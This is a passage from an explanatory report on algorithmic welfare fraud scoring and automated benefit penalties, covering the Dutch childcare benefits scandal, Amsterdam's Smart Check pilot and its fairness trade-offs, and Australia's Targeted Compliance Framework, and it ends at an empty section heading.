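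The tax authority also kept a fraud blacklist, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), from 2013 until February 2020. Staff used it to record suspicions about some 270,000 people, often on thin evidence and without telling them. A listing could lead to closer checks or the refusal of a payment plan, and a person could stay on the list after an investigation had found nothing. It covered taxes as well as benefits, so the 270,000 is not a count of childcare benefit victims. (SyRI, a data-linking system for finding welfare fraud that a Dutch court stopped in 2020, was separate from all of these.)

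### How a small error became a large debt

Parents had to show that they had paid the full cost of childcare, including their own contribution. If a parent couldn't, the benefits office treated her as entitled to nothing for that year, even if her children had attended every day. A missing signature on the childcare contract could have the same result.

Suppose a cleaner and a lawyer each have a childcare bill of €12,000 a year. The benefit covers 90 per cent of the cleaner's bill and a third of the lawyer's. Each underpays the childcare provider by €200.

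| | Cleaner | Lawyer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benefit paid in advance | €10,800 | €4,000 |
| Benefit due on the €11,800 actually paid | €10,620 | €3,933 |
| Debt if the benefit is reduced in proportion | €180 | €67 |
| Debt under the all-or-nothing rule | €10,800 | €4,000 |

The all-or-nothing rule makes the cleaner's debt 60 times as large as a proportionate one. She owes far more than the lawyer for the same mistake because her income is lower. She can't return the money because it has gone to the childcare provider. If officials find the same gap in three years of her records, she owes more than €30,000.

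With a 24-month payment plan, one year's debt would cost her €450 a month. But the benefits office refused payment plans to people it labelled as having acted with intent or gross negligence. If it already regarded parents as fraudsters, it applied that label by default, without investigating their intent, when they had to repay more than €3,000 or had received more than €10,000 in a year. Amnesty International, citing the parliamentary report of 2020, says that officials used the €3,000 threshold to process thousands of payment plan requests more quickly. The all-or-nothing rule turned small errors into large debts, which pushed parents over the threshold, and the office then treated the size of the debt as evidence of dishonesty.

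Parents owed the whole sum at once and could also be fined. Families lost their homes, went bankrupt or broke up. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. Many therefore could not have corrected the mistake even if they had kept every document.

### Why the highest court upheld the rule until 2019

In Australia, some tribunal members ruled against Robodebt, but the government continued the scheme. Dutch parents lost their cases for years at the Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State, the highest court for benefits disputes.

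The Division held that a parent who had not shown that she had paid all her childcare costs had no right to any of the benefit. It then relied on the General Income-Dependent Schemes Act of 2005, under which a person owed a reclaimed sum in full. The judges took this to mean that the benefits office had no power to reduce the debt, however harsh the result, and that the court therefore had no such power either.

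The second step was weaker, because a statement that someone owes the whole of a reclaimed sum doesn't settle how much an agency must reclaim. The judges nevertheless treated full recovery as the legislature's choice, and Dutch courts may not strike down an act of parliament for violating the constitution. Once the Division had adopted this reading, it also had the usual reasons to follow its own precedents, including equal treatment of parents whose earlier appeals had failed. The benefits office could then cite the rulings as proof that it had no choice.

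In October 2019 the Division abandoned both parts of this reasoning. It ruled that parents who had paid some of their costs could be entitled to a proportionate benefit, and that the office could reduce a repayment after weighing its consequences. The legislature hadn't rewritten the relevant provisions in the meantime, which suggests the Division could have adopted the milder reading earlier. In a 2021 review of its own rulings, the Division admitted that it had applied the strict reading for too long.

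### The regulator's findings and Amnesty's charge of racial profiling

The data protection authority began its investigation after a tip in April 2017. That July the tax authority told the regulator in writing that it held no data on Dutch applicants' second nationalities and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. In April 2019 the director of the benefits office admitted that these statements were wrong or incomplete.

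The regulator found three violations of privacy law:

- The benefits office had kept the second nationalities of Dutch citizens, which it didn't need. In May 2018 its system held records of 1.4 million people with dual nationality.
- It had used Dutch citizenship as an indicator in the model from at least March 2016 to October 2018. The tax authority itself dated this use back to 2013.
- It had used nationality in its searches for organised fraud.

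The regulator classed the second and third violations as discriminatory too. Nationality can be relevant because foreigners must live in the country lawfully to receive childcare benefit. But the model's indicator recorded only whether applicants were Dutch citizens, so the many foreigners who lived there lawfully also got higher scores. The regulator pointed out that the office could have used an indicator that combined nationality with residence status, as the legal test does. The office eventually dropped the citizenship indicator because retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict errors, and might well have kept it otherwise.

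In its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens fined the finance minister a total of €2.75 million for the three violations. The minister had accepted the regulator's findings. In April 2022 the regulator imposed a further €3.7 million fine over the blacklist. A ministry pays such fines out of public money, so the main effect of both decisions was probably to put the facts on record.

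The scorecards the regulator examined show that the model counted anyone with a Dutch passport as Dutch. This contradicts the frequent claim in news reports and academic articles, including Bouwmeester's, that the model targeted people with a second nationality. The confusion may have begun with the manual fraud searches, where dual nationality did appear.

The regulator did not find enough evidence of discrimination by race or ethnicity. It could not establish that the benefits office intended to distinguish between people on those grounds or could have foreseen that it would. Amnesty International disagrees and calls the model racial profiling. It argues that nationality is part of ethnicity, and that scoring foreigners as riskier means assuming that people of the same origin share a tendency to cheat. It also cites officials who referred to families with Caribbean roots as an "Antillean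 nest".

That remark is good evidence of the officials' attitudes, but it can't explain the model's scores, because people from the Dutch Caribbean are Dutch citizens. Amnesty International's case against the model has better support from another indicator the model scored, the age of a person's citizen number. According to the office's own documentation, its purpose was to work out how long someone had been in the Netherlands. The government published that documentation with Rijksoverheid's *Kamerbrief over openbaarmaking risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* (2021), a month after Amnesty International's report. Removing the citizenship question in 2018 would not have stopped the model from singling out recent immigrants if this indicator remained.

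### Two parliamentary inquiries and a resignation

Four government advisory bodies warned in 2016 and 2017 that the design of the benefits system could quickly get people into serious financial trouble. The Ombudsman reported on the 232 families in August 2017. The scandal became widely known in 2018, but parliament did not appoint a committee to question those responsible until July 2020. The committee's report that December, *Unprecedented Injustice*, found that for years parents had had no chance to prove their innocence. Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021, two months before a scheduled election, after which Rutte became prime minister again.

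After the first committee established what happened, a second investigated why and examined fraud policy across the benefits system. Its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* (Dutch House of Representatives, 2024), blamed all three branches of government. Ministers had drafted bad laws, parliament had passed them, and agencies had acted unlawfully. Members of parliament and journalists had also pushed for toughness on fraud. In the committee's view, the administrative courts had known how devastating the results were and still failed to protect people.

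The committee treated data and risk scoring as one part of this failure. It found that agencies had ignored legal safeguards and shared risk scores they could not substantiate. Most of its recommendations concern other things, such as allowing courts to test laws against the constitution, moving the Division out of the Council of State (which also advises the government on legislation), giving people a right to personal contact with officials, and eventually abolishing the system of benefits paid in advance. The committee warned that the scandal could happen again tomorrow.

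### Compensation and the count of victims

In December 2020 the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused of fraud, and more to those with larger losses. It had originally expected several thousand victims. Many more came forward, and the published totals count different groups:

| Number | Whom it counts |
| --- | --- |
| 26,000 | Estimate of people wrongly treated as deliberate fraudsters, 2012–2018 (Bouwmeester) |
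| 42,000 | People who had come forward as victims by mid-2021, of whom 19,000 had received at least €30,000 (Amnesty International) |
| 44,000 | People who had received compensation by June 2026 (NL Times) |
| 4,451 | People selected by the model for a childcare check whom the government later recognised, provisionally or finally, as victims (benefits office) |

The recovery operation was slow and complicated, and Amnesty International objected that it offered nothing specifically for discrimination. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 compensation recipients had not been victims. NRC relied on internal documents and seven closely involved sources, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). At the minimum payment, compensation for those 20,000 people would total €600 million.

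The government had decided that the tax authority was biased against a parent if it stopped her benefit without first sending a "stop letter" and giving her a chance to respond. Many parents said they never got one, and the government chose to believe them, assuming its own records were incomplete. Officials warned from the start that the records showed letters to many of these parents. Successive state secretaries blocked the use of those records. According to NRC's sources, the state secretaries and senior officials feared accusations of treating parents unfairly again. In 2026 the government's audit service concluded that there was no doubt about the records' accuracy.

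The ministry did not explicitly deny the figure, but said it could not reach a well-founded conclusion without reassessing every file. That is a fair point, though it also suits the ministry. A record that the office sent a letter undermines the ground for a parent's compensation, but it doesn't show that she read the letter or that the office was right to take away her whole benefit. Some of the 20,000 may have suffered from the all-or-nothing rule but received money on the wrong ground, and others may have suffered no injustice.

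The government, which had once assumed that a parent without a document was a fraudster, now assumed that a parent's account was true even when its own records contradicted it. The second mistake cost public money and may have delayed help for people with stronger claims, but it didn't bankrupt anyone.

### Did an algorithm cause the scandal?

The best available figures, from the benefits office itself, suggest that the model's selections do not account for most of the victims. Between 2014 and 2019 the model selected 20,022 people for childcare checks, and the government later recognised 4,451 of them as victims. That is about a tenth of the 44,000 people who eventually received compensation. The comparison is rough because the 4,451 figure dates from an earlier stage of the recovery operation, both totals include people whose claims NRC's reporting puts in doubt, and there are no usable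 data for 2013. Still, only a very large error would change the conclusion.

Bouwmeester dates the wrongful accusations from 2012, the year before the model started, and the 232 families in the Ombudsman's report came from a group investigation. Without the model, officials would still have had the tips, the nationality searches and the all-or-nothing rule.

The model cannot be considered harmless, because it exposed parents to checks they might otherwise have escaped, and its scores also reached the teams looking for organised fraud. More than a fifth of the people it selected later counted as victims, and 2,023 of them received the label of intent or gross negligence after their check. Some would doubtless have got into trouble anyway, since poor single parents with large benefits were at risk from every kind of investigation. Nobody can say how many of these parents came to harm because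 of the model without a comparison using random samples and control groups, which the government's 2022 study recommended for such models in future.

The law, and how officials and judges applied it, mostly determined whether a check ruined a family. If the benefits office had reduced payments in proportion from the start, a parent whom the model flagged unfairly would have faced a delay, a demand for documents and perhaps a bill for €180, though the discrimination would have been just as unlawful. Even with a perfectly fair model, officials would still have demanded the whole €10,800 back from some parents with a €200 gap in their records.

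## Fraud scoring for welfare: Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

In 2019 Amsterdam's welfare department began designing a risk model meant to avoid the faults of earlier ones, including the childcare model. The city tested it for bias, published how it worked, asked welfare recipients for their views and tried it on real applications, but then abandoned it. The attempt is unusually well documented because the city ran journalists' tests on its data and gave them the results. Amsterdam was trying to improve on systems like SyRI, also Dutch, and a fraud model used in Rotterdam.

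### The SyRI judgment

SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) was a national data-matching system. Municipalities, the tax authority and benefit agencies could jointly ask the minister of social affairs to link their records. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, fines, taxes, property, housing, education, pensions, debts and health insurance. The Hague District Court (2020) found it "hard to imagine any type of personal data" that the law left out.

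A government processor replaced names and addresses with codes, then ran the linked records through a risk model. The model added points for each warning sign, such as claiming one benefit as single and another as married. If the total passed a cut-off, analysts at the labour inspectorate received the person's real name. They then decided whether to report her to the agencies as worth investigating, and nobody told her about the report unless she asked.

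Civil rights groups and a trade union sued, with Alston's support. In February 2020, the court ruled that the SyRI law breached the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The court agreed with the government that fighting benefit fraud could justify some intrusion, and it didn't require proof in advance that SyRI worked. But the law did not disclose the warning signs, how the model worked or how the inspectorate had validated it. People therefore had no practical way to contest a report, and the court could not check whether the model discriminated, which was a serious gap because the government had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. The law also required no independent review before a project began.

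*Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) concludes that the judgment's immediate effects were limited because the court ruled only on the circumstances of the case. A city that published its model and let outsiders examine it could reasonably hope to answer the court's main objection.

### Rotterdam's model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam scored its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients with a model that the consultancy Accenture helped build. The city referred about 1,000 of the highest scorers for investigation each year. Some only had to send in documents, while investigators went into the homes of others, reportedly sifting through laundry and counting toothbrushes. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model and its code, along with training data that the city had accidentally left in the source code of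 a file.

The model used 315 inputs, including caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. To isolate the effect of gender, the journalists made two copies of the data, one listing everyone as a man and one listing everyone as a woman, and scored both. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be placed in the high-risk group. A similar test found that people with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely to be placed there as people with good Dutch. Age affected the score more than anything else, and young people scored highest, although the training data included only 52 people under 27, compared with about 880 in a representative set of that size.

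The model also performed poorly. In its own evaluation, the city found the model only 50 per cent more accurate than picking people at random. Random checks found that about 21 per cent of recipients had broken a rule, deliberately or not. If the city was comparing the share of selected people who had broken a rule, that share was about 32 per cent for the model, and about two out of three people it picked had done nothing wrong.

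Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021 after the city's own tests found bias that it could not remove. Lighthouse Reports never got the results of the investigations, so it could not tell whether the groups with high scores broke the rules more often.

### How Smart Check worked

A caseworker reads each application for social assistance in Amsterdam and may pass it to investigators. They can demand bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit her home unannounced, and her payments may be late in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city meant its Smart Check model to take over the caseworker's first screening. It wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them finding real problems, and projected that the model would save €2.4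 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each input so that staff can see what raised a score. Officials using the childcare model could not see this. Smart Check had 15 inputs, including previous benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

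*Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a government list of public-sector algorithms, describes how staff handled flagged claims. One enforcement officer checked whether the flag was justified, a second investigated, and an official from another department decided the claim. The city also trained staff not to rely too heavily on the model.

The training data were the weakest part of the design. They came from 3,400 past investigations, more than half of which investigators had labelled as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

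### Choosing a measure of fairness

The city considered a model fair if it performed equally well for different groups, but there are many ways to measure performance. Lighthouse Reports published these results for the first version of Smart Check:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
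| Share wrongly flagged among those with nothing to investigate (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures, but Dutch applicants fared worse on the last because flags on them were more likely to be mistakes.

Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly. However, a model can meet this standard and still be more likely to flag blameless applicants in one group than in another. The rates in the table imply that about 47 per cent of Dutch applicants and 60 per cent of non-Dutch applicants warranted investigation. If the model had wrongly flagged exactly 14 per cent of each group, it would have passed the city's test. Yet a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would have had a 35 per cent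 chance of being flagged, compared with 26 per cent for a Dutch one, because a smaller proportion of non-Dutch applicants were blameless.

Better engineering can't generally remove such conflicts. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions that a fair risk score might have to meet:

- The score is *calibrated*, so that in every group 30 per cent of the people who score 0.3 have a real error in their claim.
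- People with errors have the same average score, *y*, in every group.
- People without errors have the same average score, *x*, in every group.

If a proportion *p* of a group has errors, calibration means that the group's average score is also *p*. But that average is made up of the scores of people with and without errors, so

p = p·y + (1 − p)·x, which rearranges to p = x / (1 − y + x).

For any given *x* and *y*, only one *p* is possible, so two groups with different error rates can't both meet the conditions. The exception is a perfect model, with *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, where the formula becomes 0/0 and any error rate meets the conditions.

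Simple flags have the same problem. Suppose a model catches 60 per cent of errors and wrongly flags 10 per cent of everyone else in two groups of 1,000 people, one with 100 errors and the other with 200. In the first group it makes 60 correct flags and 90 wrong ones, so 60 per cent of its flags are wrong. In the second it makes 120 correct flags and 80 wrong ones, so 40 per cent are wrong.

The proof means that some gap will remain whenever error rates differ and predictions are imperfect, so officials have to decide which gap to accept. It doesn't establish Lighthouse Reports' stronger claim that reducing bias on one measure will always increase it on another, because a poor model could improve on several measures at once if it had better data.

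### Correcting the model for nationality

The city tried the first version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

The city also measured its caseworkers' mistakes, which agencies rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

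To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each training case counted. Among cases that had warranted investigation, they gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. Among cases that hadn't, they did the reverse. This weakened the link the model had learned between errors and characteristics common among non-Western applicants. (Nationality was still not an input, but the city needed to know it to make the correction.)

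The correction almost eliminated the gap in wrong flags between Western and non-Western applicants, but the difference in false discovery rates grew. Parents had already been more likely than other applicants to be flagged wrongly, and the correction widened this gap, which the city had never checked for. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that reweighting could leave smaller groups, such as migrant women, worse off even if the overall figures for migrants looked fair.

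### The live pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the corrected model over several months. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations mostly increased, while the chance that an investigation was justified barely changed. The bias had also reversed, so that women were now 22 per cent more likely than men to be flagged wrongly, and Dutch nationals were more likely than other applicants. Caseworkers had tended to make the same mistakes.

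The city gives a more favourable account on its research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, reporting that the model seemed to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The claim of fewer false positives is hard to reconcile with the journalists' results, since more flags with the same accuracy would mean more people wrongly flagged. The journalists' version has better support because they published the underlying totals, which the city had calculated for them.

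However, neither side had a proper comparison with caseworkers. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced caseworkers' screening during the pilot. According to the Pulitzer Center story, a human reviewed the same applications, but this may refer to the officers who checked the flags. An officer who knows the model has flagged an application is not judging it independently.

### When errors are rarer than in the training data

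Smart Check probably flagged too many people because errors were much rarer among real applicants than in its training data. A model's flags can look far more reliable on such data than they are in use. Suppose 500 of 10,000 claimants are overpaid, and a model flags 60 per cent of those 500 and 10 per cent of the rest. The right-hand column shows the same model in a population where half the claimants are overpaid, roughly the proportion of problem cases in the Amsterdam and Rotterdam training data.

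| | 5% overpaid | 50% overpaid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overpaid claimants | 500 | 5,000 |
| Correct flags | 300 | 3,000 |
| Wrong flags | 950 | 500 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 76% | 14% |

An agency that tested this model only on data like those in the right-hand column would expect one in seven flags to be wrong, but in real use three in four would be wrong.

Lighthouse Reports thinks Amsterdam could easily have reduced the number of flags by raising the threshold. The bias reversal is harder to explain. It may have been partly chance, because a pilot of 1,600 applications leaves fairly few wrongly flagged people in each group.

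### Why the city stopped

The people Smart Check was meant to help had opposed it from the start. City staff presented the plan in late 2021 to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 members that included benefit recipients and their advocates. In March 2022 the council called for an end to the project, arguing that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent and that processing everyone's data to find them was disproportionate. In response, the city dropped age and some other inputs but continued the project. Elected city councillors did not hear about it until March 2023.

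In early November 2023, De Zwart recommended ending the pilot, arguing that it risked automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown a benefit large enough to justify that risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. The project's manager had wanted about another year of testing. By the city's estimate, the work had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

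The city went back to its caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that this meant choosing a process that was also biased. He has a point, because the city required a degree of certainty from the model that it had never required from its staff. But the pilot hadn't reduced the number of investigations either, so the model had lost much of its justification even without the bias. Amsterdam promised a report on bias among caseworkers, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times.

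### The case for scoring, and the trouble with past investigations

An agency that can't investigate everyone has to choose whom to investigate. Until 2007, Amsterdam avoided this choice by visiting every applicant at home. In the example with 500 overpaid claimants, the model finds 300 of them with 1,250 checks. To find 300 by random selection, the agency would have to check about 6,000 people, 5,700 of whom had been paid correctly. So even a model whose flags are mostly wrong can spare thousands of people an investigation. Finding overpayments early also keeps debts small, as Rotterdam argued in defence of its checks. And an agency can test and adjust a model more easily than a caseworker's hunches.

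All of this assumes that the model can find people who have made errors. Its training data show only what investigators found among the people they chose to investigate, and their choices can bias the model. Rotterdam's data mixed random checks with anonymous tips and with campaigns aimed at particular groups, such as young men in one neighbourhood. Suppose men and women make errors equally often, but investigators find errors in 40 per cent of cases that start with a tip and 20 per cent of those from campaigns. If most of the women in the data came from tips and most of the men from campaigns, the model will rate women as riskier. The agency will then investigate more women and use the results to train the next version.

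Tests on the same data won't expose this fault, but random checks can, because they show how often each group makes errors when nobody has chosen whom to investigate. Random checks can't correct for investigators who judge some groups more harshly, and they require investigating people whom nobody suspects.

Whether the gains are worth it depends partly on how much fraud there is. An article on Denmark from the Pulitzer Center gives estimates of fraud at 0.39 per cent of all benefits paid in France and 0.2 per cent in the Netherlands. These figures measure money, so they are compatible with Rotterdam's finding that 21 per cent of recipients had broken some rule, perhaps often by mistake. Many people who make such mistakes need help with a form more than an investigation. Hilde Weerts, who studies fairness in algorithms, suggests in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*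 that preventing fraud in the first place might be better. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to assistance but had not applied.

### France, Denmark and Sweden

France's family benefits agency, CNAF, uses an algorithm that scores half the country's population, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Suspicion Machines*. The agency told the journalists that it had never audited its model for bias. By 2025 campaigners were taking the agency to court, claiming that the algorithm discriminated against disabled people and those on low incomes. Denmark's benefits agency can now search nine state databases, up from three, and uses them in several fraud models. One, called Really Single, is meant to predict whether people who claim extra payments as single really live alone. It treats "atypical" living patterns as a warning sign, as Amnesty International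 explained in an article for GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. People with merely unusual households are therefore more likely to come under suspicion.

The evidence of bias is stronger in Sweden, because random checks there provide a comparison. Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet found in 2024 that a model at the social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan, was more than 1.5 times as likely to select women as men for investigation. The random checks showed that women made no more mistakes than men. The agency stopped using the model, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*. In June 2025 the Swedish data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry into how the agency selected parents for checks on benefits for caring for sick children, which it later closed, according to its *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt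 dataskyddsförordningen*. But in 2026 Försäkringskassan reported that it was still developing and evaluating risk profiles to choose whom to check.

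## Benefits that stop when work activity is not recorded: Australia and US Medicaid

Fraud models such as Smart Check are used to find people who may be getting money they don't qualify for. Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework and the new work requirements in Medicaid (US public health insurance for people on low incomes) apply to people who are poor enough to qualify. Both use the threat of losing income or health cover to make people look for work, train or do a job. Legislatures openly adopted this coercion as policy. Its fairness depends partly on whether the penalties fall on people who refused to do what the law required or on people who did it but couldn't get it recorded.

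### From a missed appointment to a cancelled payment

The Australian Parliament created the framework in 2018 to penalise people who persistently neglect their "mutual obligations", the tasks they must do in return for an unemployment payment. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy and the software. Services Australia, which took over from the department that ran Robodebt, pays the benefits and decides most penalties. Contracted organisations called providers help people find work but also report them for missing tasks. About 700,000 people were in the main program in May 2025, and 29 per cent of them used a website instead of a provider.

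DEWR explained the process to the Senate in DEWR's *Secretary's opening statement to Senate Education and Employment References Committee* (2025), and the government's manual for decision-makers, Guides to Social Policy Law's *Financial penalties*, adds the scale of penalties. At full strength the framework works like this:

1. A job seeker agrees to a plan with tasks such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. She must also record what she has done in an online account, so a task she did but didn't record can look like one she missed.
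2. If she misses a task, she has five business days to give a valid reason or "reconnect" by doing what the provider now asks. If she does neither, her payment stops until she reconnects. If she hasn't done so within four weeks of being told to, she can lose the payment altogether.
3. A provider that sees no valid reason for the failure also gives her a demerit, which lasts six months. After three demerits the provider interviews her to check whether her tasks suit her circumstances. After five, Services Australia makes its own assessment. If either finds that the tasks are beyond her, her demerits go back to zero.
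4. If Services Australia finds her capable, she enters the "Penalty Zone", where a missed task stops her payment at once, without the five days. The first failure without a reasonable excuse costs her half a fortnight's payment, and the second costs all of it. The third ends the payment, and she must wait four weeks and apply again.

Someone on $800 a fortnight would lose $400 for the first failure, $800 for the second and $1,600 over four weeks for the third, a total of $2,800. The basic payment was already below the poverty line, which the Ombudsman put at $978 a fortnight for a single adult. A person who refuses a suitable job can lose four weeks' payment even with no demerits.

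She can appeal against a penalty and get the money back if she wins, but she doesn't get paid while she waits. Demerits are harder to challenge. Services Australia says it can't review or remove them, and sends people back to the provider that gave the demerit or to a DEWR phone line.

People therefore lose the payment in two main ways. Persistent failure in the Penalty Zone led to 985 cancellations in a little over two years. In *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, the Antipoverty Centre (2026) counted more than 80,000 cancellations in a single year for failure to reconnect within four weeks and under related rules. The official investigations concentrated on the Penalty Zone cancellations.

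### Software that kept applying the old law

In February 2025 DEWR told the Senate about three sets of software defects. The first had kept 1,165 people in the Penalty Zone too long since the framework began in 2018, so they lost money for failures that should not have been penalised financially. DEWR's technical staff noticed the defect in 2020 but misjudged it because the government had suspended obligations during the pandemic, and it was not fixed until August 2023. The fix created the second defect, which affected 73 people. The third, also dating from 2018, put 88 people into the Penalty Zone even though one of their five demerits had been withdrawn. DEWR repaid about 1,280 people a total of $1.23 million.

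The legal fault was more serious. Until April 2022, the law said the decision-maker "must" reduce or cancel the payment of anyone who persistently failed to meet obligations without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so an official now also had to decide whether losing the payment was the right response for that person. Someone who missed a morning appointment but turned up that afternoon, for example, might deserve no penalty.

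The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) explains that an official at Services Australia still decided whether a person had an excuse. But nobody had changed the software, so as soon as the official recorded that she had none, the system cancelled her payment without anyone reviewing the penalty. The Ombudsman found that these cancellations, which affected 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024, were unlawful.

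DEWR said it had planned no changes because the amendment was meant to reflect existing practice. Its policy staff had also assumed that its lawyers understood how the automation worked. This looks more like carelessness than the concealment in Robodebt. But DEWR had known for years that the software made mistakes, and advocacy groups had warned Parliament about automation while it was considering the amendment. DEWR told the Senate that it stopped the cancellations as soon as it concluded, in July 2024, that they might be invalid, but the Ombudsman found a significant delay between when DEWR identified the error and when it paused the cancellations. After the pause, the system wrongly cancelled another 45 people's payments under a different provision.

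The same 2022 law required DEWR's Secretary to issue a Digital Protections Framework, with rules on matters such as natural justice and freedom from bias in online employment services. By August 2025 it still did not exist. DEWR had delayed it after the Royal Commission into Robodebt, another automated welfare scheme, so that it would fit with a government-wide policy on automated decisions.

The government also commissioned the consultancy Deloitte to examine the software, and Deloitte concluded in June 2025 that the system had become unstable and that nobody could vouch for the integrity of its decisions. DEWR's *Secretary statement on progress under the Targeted Compliance Framework Integrity Assurance program* acknowledges that Deloitte had to correct faulty references in its report, but the department's own admissions support the main conclusion. Brookes, in *Australia's automated compliance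 tech a global outlier*, reported that Australia stood out in Deloitte's comparison with other countries for a system that assumes non-compliance and is built to penalise it.

### How often providers were wrong

Even correct software would have acted on the providers' reports. Between April 2022 and July 2024, Services Australia investigated 18,170 alleged failures by people in the Penalty Zone and dismissed 27 per cent of them after talking to the person. That is about 4,900 false positives, if a good excuse counts as meeting the condition, as it does in law. In each case, the person's payment was supposed to stop as soon as the provider reported the failure.

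The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) gives the reasons for the rejections. In 21 per cent of the rejected reports, a medical condition had kept the person away. In another 21 per cent, the person had confused requirements, for instance by turning up on the wrong day. In 7 per cent, the person had done what the plan required or had never received proper notice, so there had been no failure.

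The assessment before the Penalty Zone had an even higher rate of reversal. Services Australia carried out 3,820 of these assessments in three months of 2024, on people who had already collected five demerits, and found that 51 per cent could not meet the requirements their provider had set. The most common reason was that they disclosed something new about themselves, so the outcome depended heavily on whether someone was willing to tell a stranger on the telephone about an illness or an addiction. The figure doesn't show that providers ignored what they knew, and it can't be applied to job seekers in general, because the people who get this far are the ones who struggle with their tasks.

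First Nations people made up 46 per cent of those whose payments were unlawfully stopped, but 16 per cent of people using the providers' services. Nearly a quarter of those cut off had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness or homelessness.

DEWR rarely punished providers for bad reports. Over two years it put one provider on a performance improvement plan and asked 29 to explain inappropriate use of the framework. Arena's *Social Coercion After Robodebt*, an essay by a critic of the whole system, argues that payment-by-results contracts reward providers for policing people instead of helping them. The overturn rates fit that argument, though overwork or poor record-keeping would produce them too.

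To decide compensation for the 964 people, DEWR first assessed whether each person would have lost the payment anyway if an official had used the discretion properly, a check the software had never performed. By December 2025 it had repaid 604 people about $873,000, an average of about $1,445 each. The others could send in more evidence, and anyone who wanted money for further losses, such as late fees, had to make a separate claim. The Ombudsman called this unfair because it made people find old records to fix the agencies' mistake.

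### The pause and the restart

DEWR stopped using one power after another as its lawyers worked through the legislation. It stopped cancelling payments for persistent failure in July 2024 and for failing to reconnect in September 2024. By October 2025 it had paused all reductions and cancellations for missed obligations. It never paused ordinary suspensions, so people's payments could still stop.

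Two of the paused powers returned on 26 October 2026. DEWR can again cancel the payment of someone who doesn't reconnect within four weeks, and suspend the payment of someone who refuses suitable work. DEWR's Secretary had made the restart conditional on testing and better guidance. Duggan's *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* reports that DEWR expects to bring back the remaining penalties in early 2027, and that the government has promised human involvement in key decisions about them. Until those penalties return, DEWR moves anyone who enters the Penalty Zone back out of it.

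The government set aside $44 million in December 2025, largely for these human decision-makers. A welfare advocate quoted by The Point objected that extra staff at Services Australia would not help people whose payments the providers put on hold. That is correct about suspensions, because they happen before the new staff would step in. For the Penalty Zone, the Ombudsman had suggested the simpler remedy of giving people the same five days as everyone else.

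Five advocacy groups on DEWR's consultative panel opposed the October restart. They complained that the department had not answered their questions about legality, and that people routinely waited more than three hours on the phone line for help with penalties. The Digital Protections Framework was also still a draft when the cancellations resumed. DEWR had finished consulting on it in September and was considering the responses.

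The two sides also disagree about how many people the old cancellations harmed. Economic Justice Australia, a network of legal centres, estimates that about 310,000 people were cut off illegally. Cedar News' *50,000 people could get compensation for unlawful Centrelink suspensions* (2026) reported that the government has invited more than 50,000 people to claim compensation. The government's figure is closer to a count of the people the department thinks probably lost out.

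DEWR defends the smaller number by saying that it contacted people up to four times in about four weeks, and that many who never replied no longer needed the payment. Its earlier data showed that a large majority of them had jobs three months later. Some of these people surely did stop claiming by choice. But the data can't separate people who had already found work from people who couldn't pay for rent or food until they did.

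### Two neighbouring disputes

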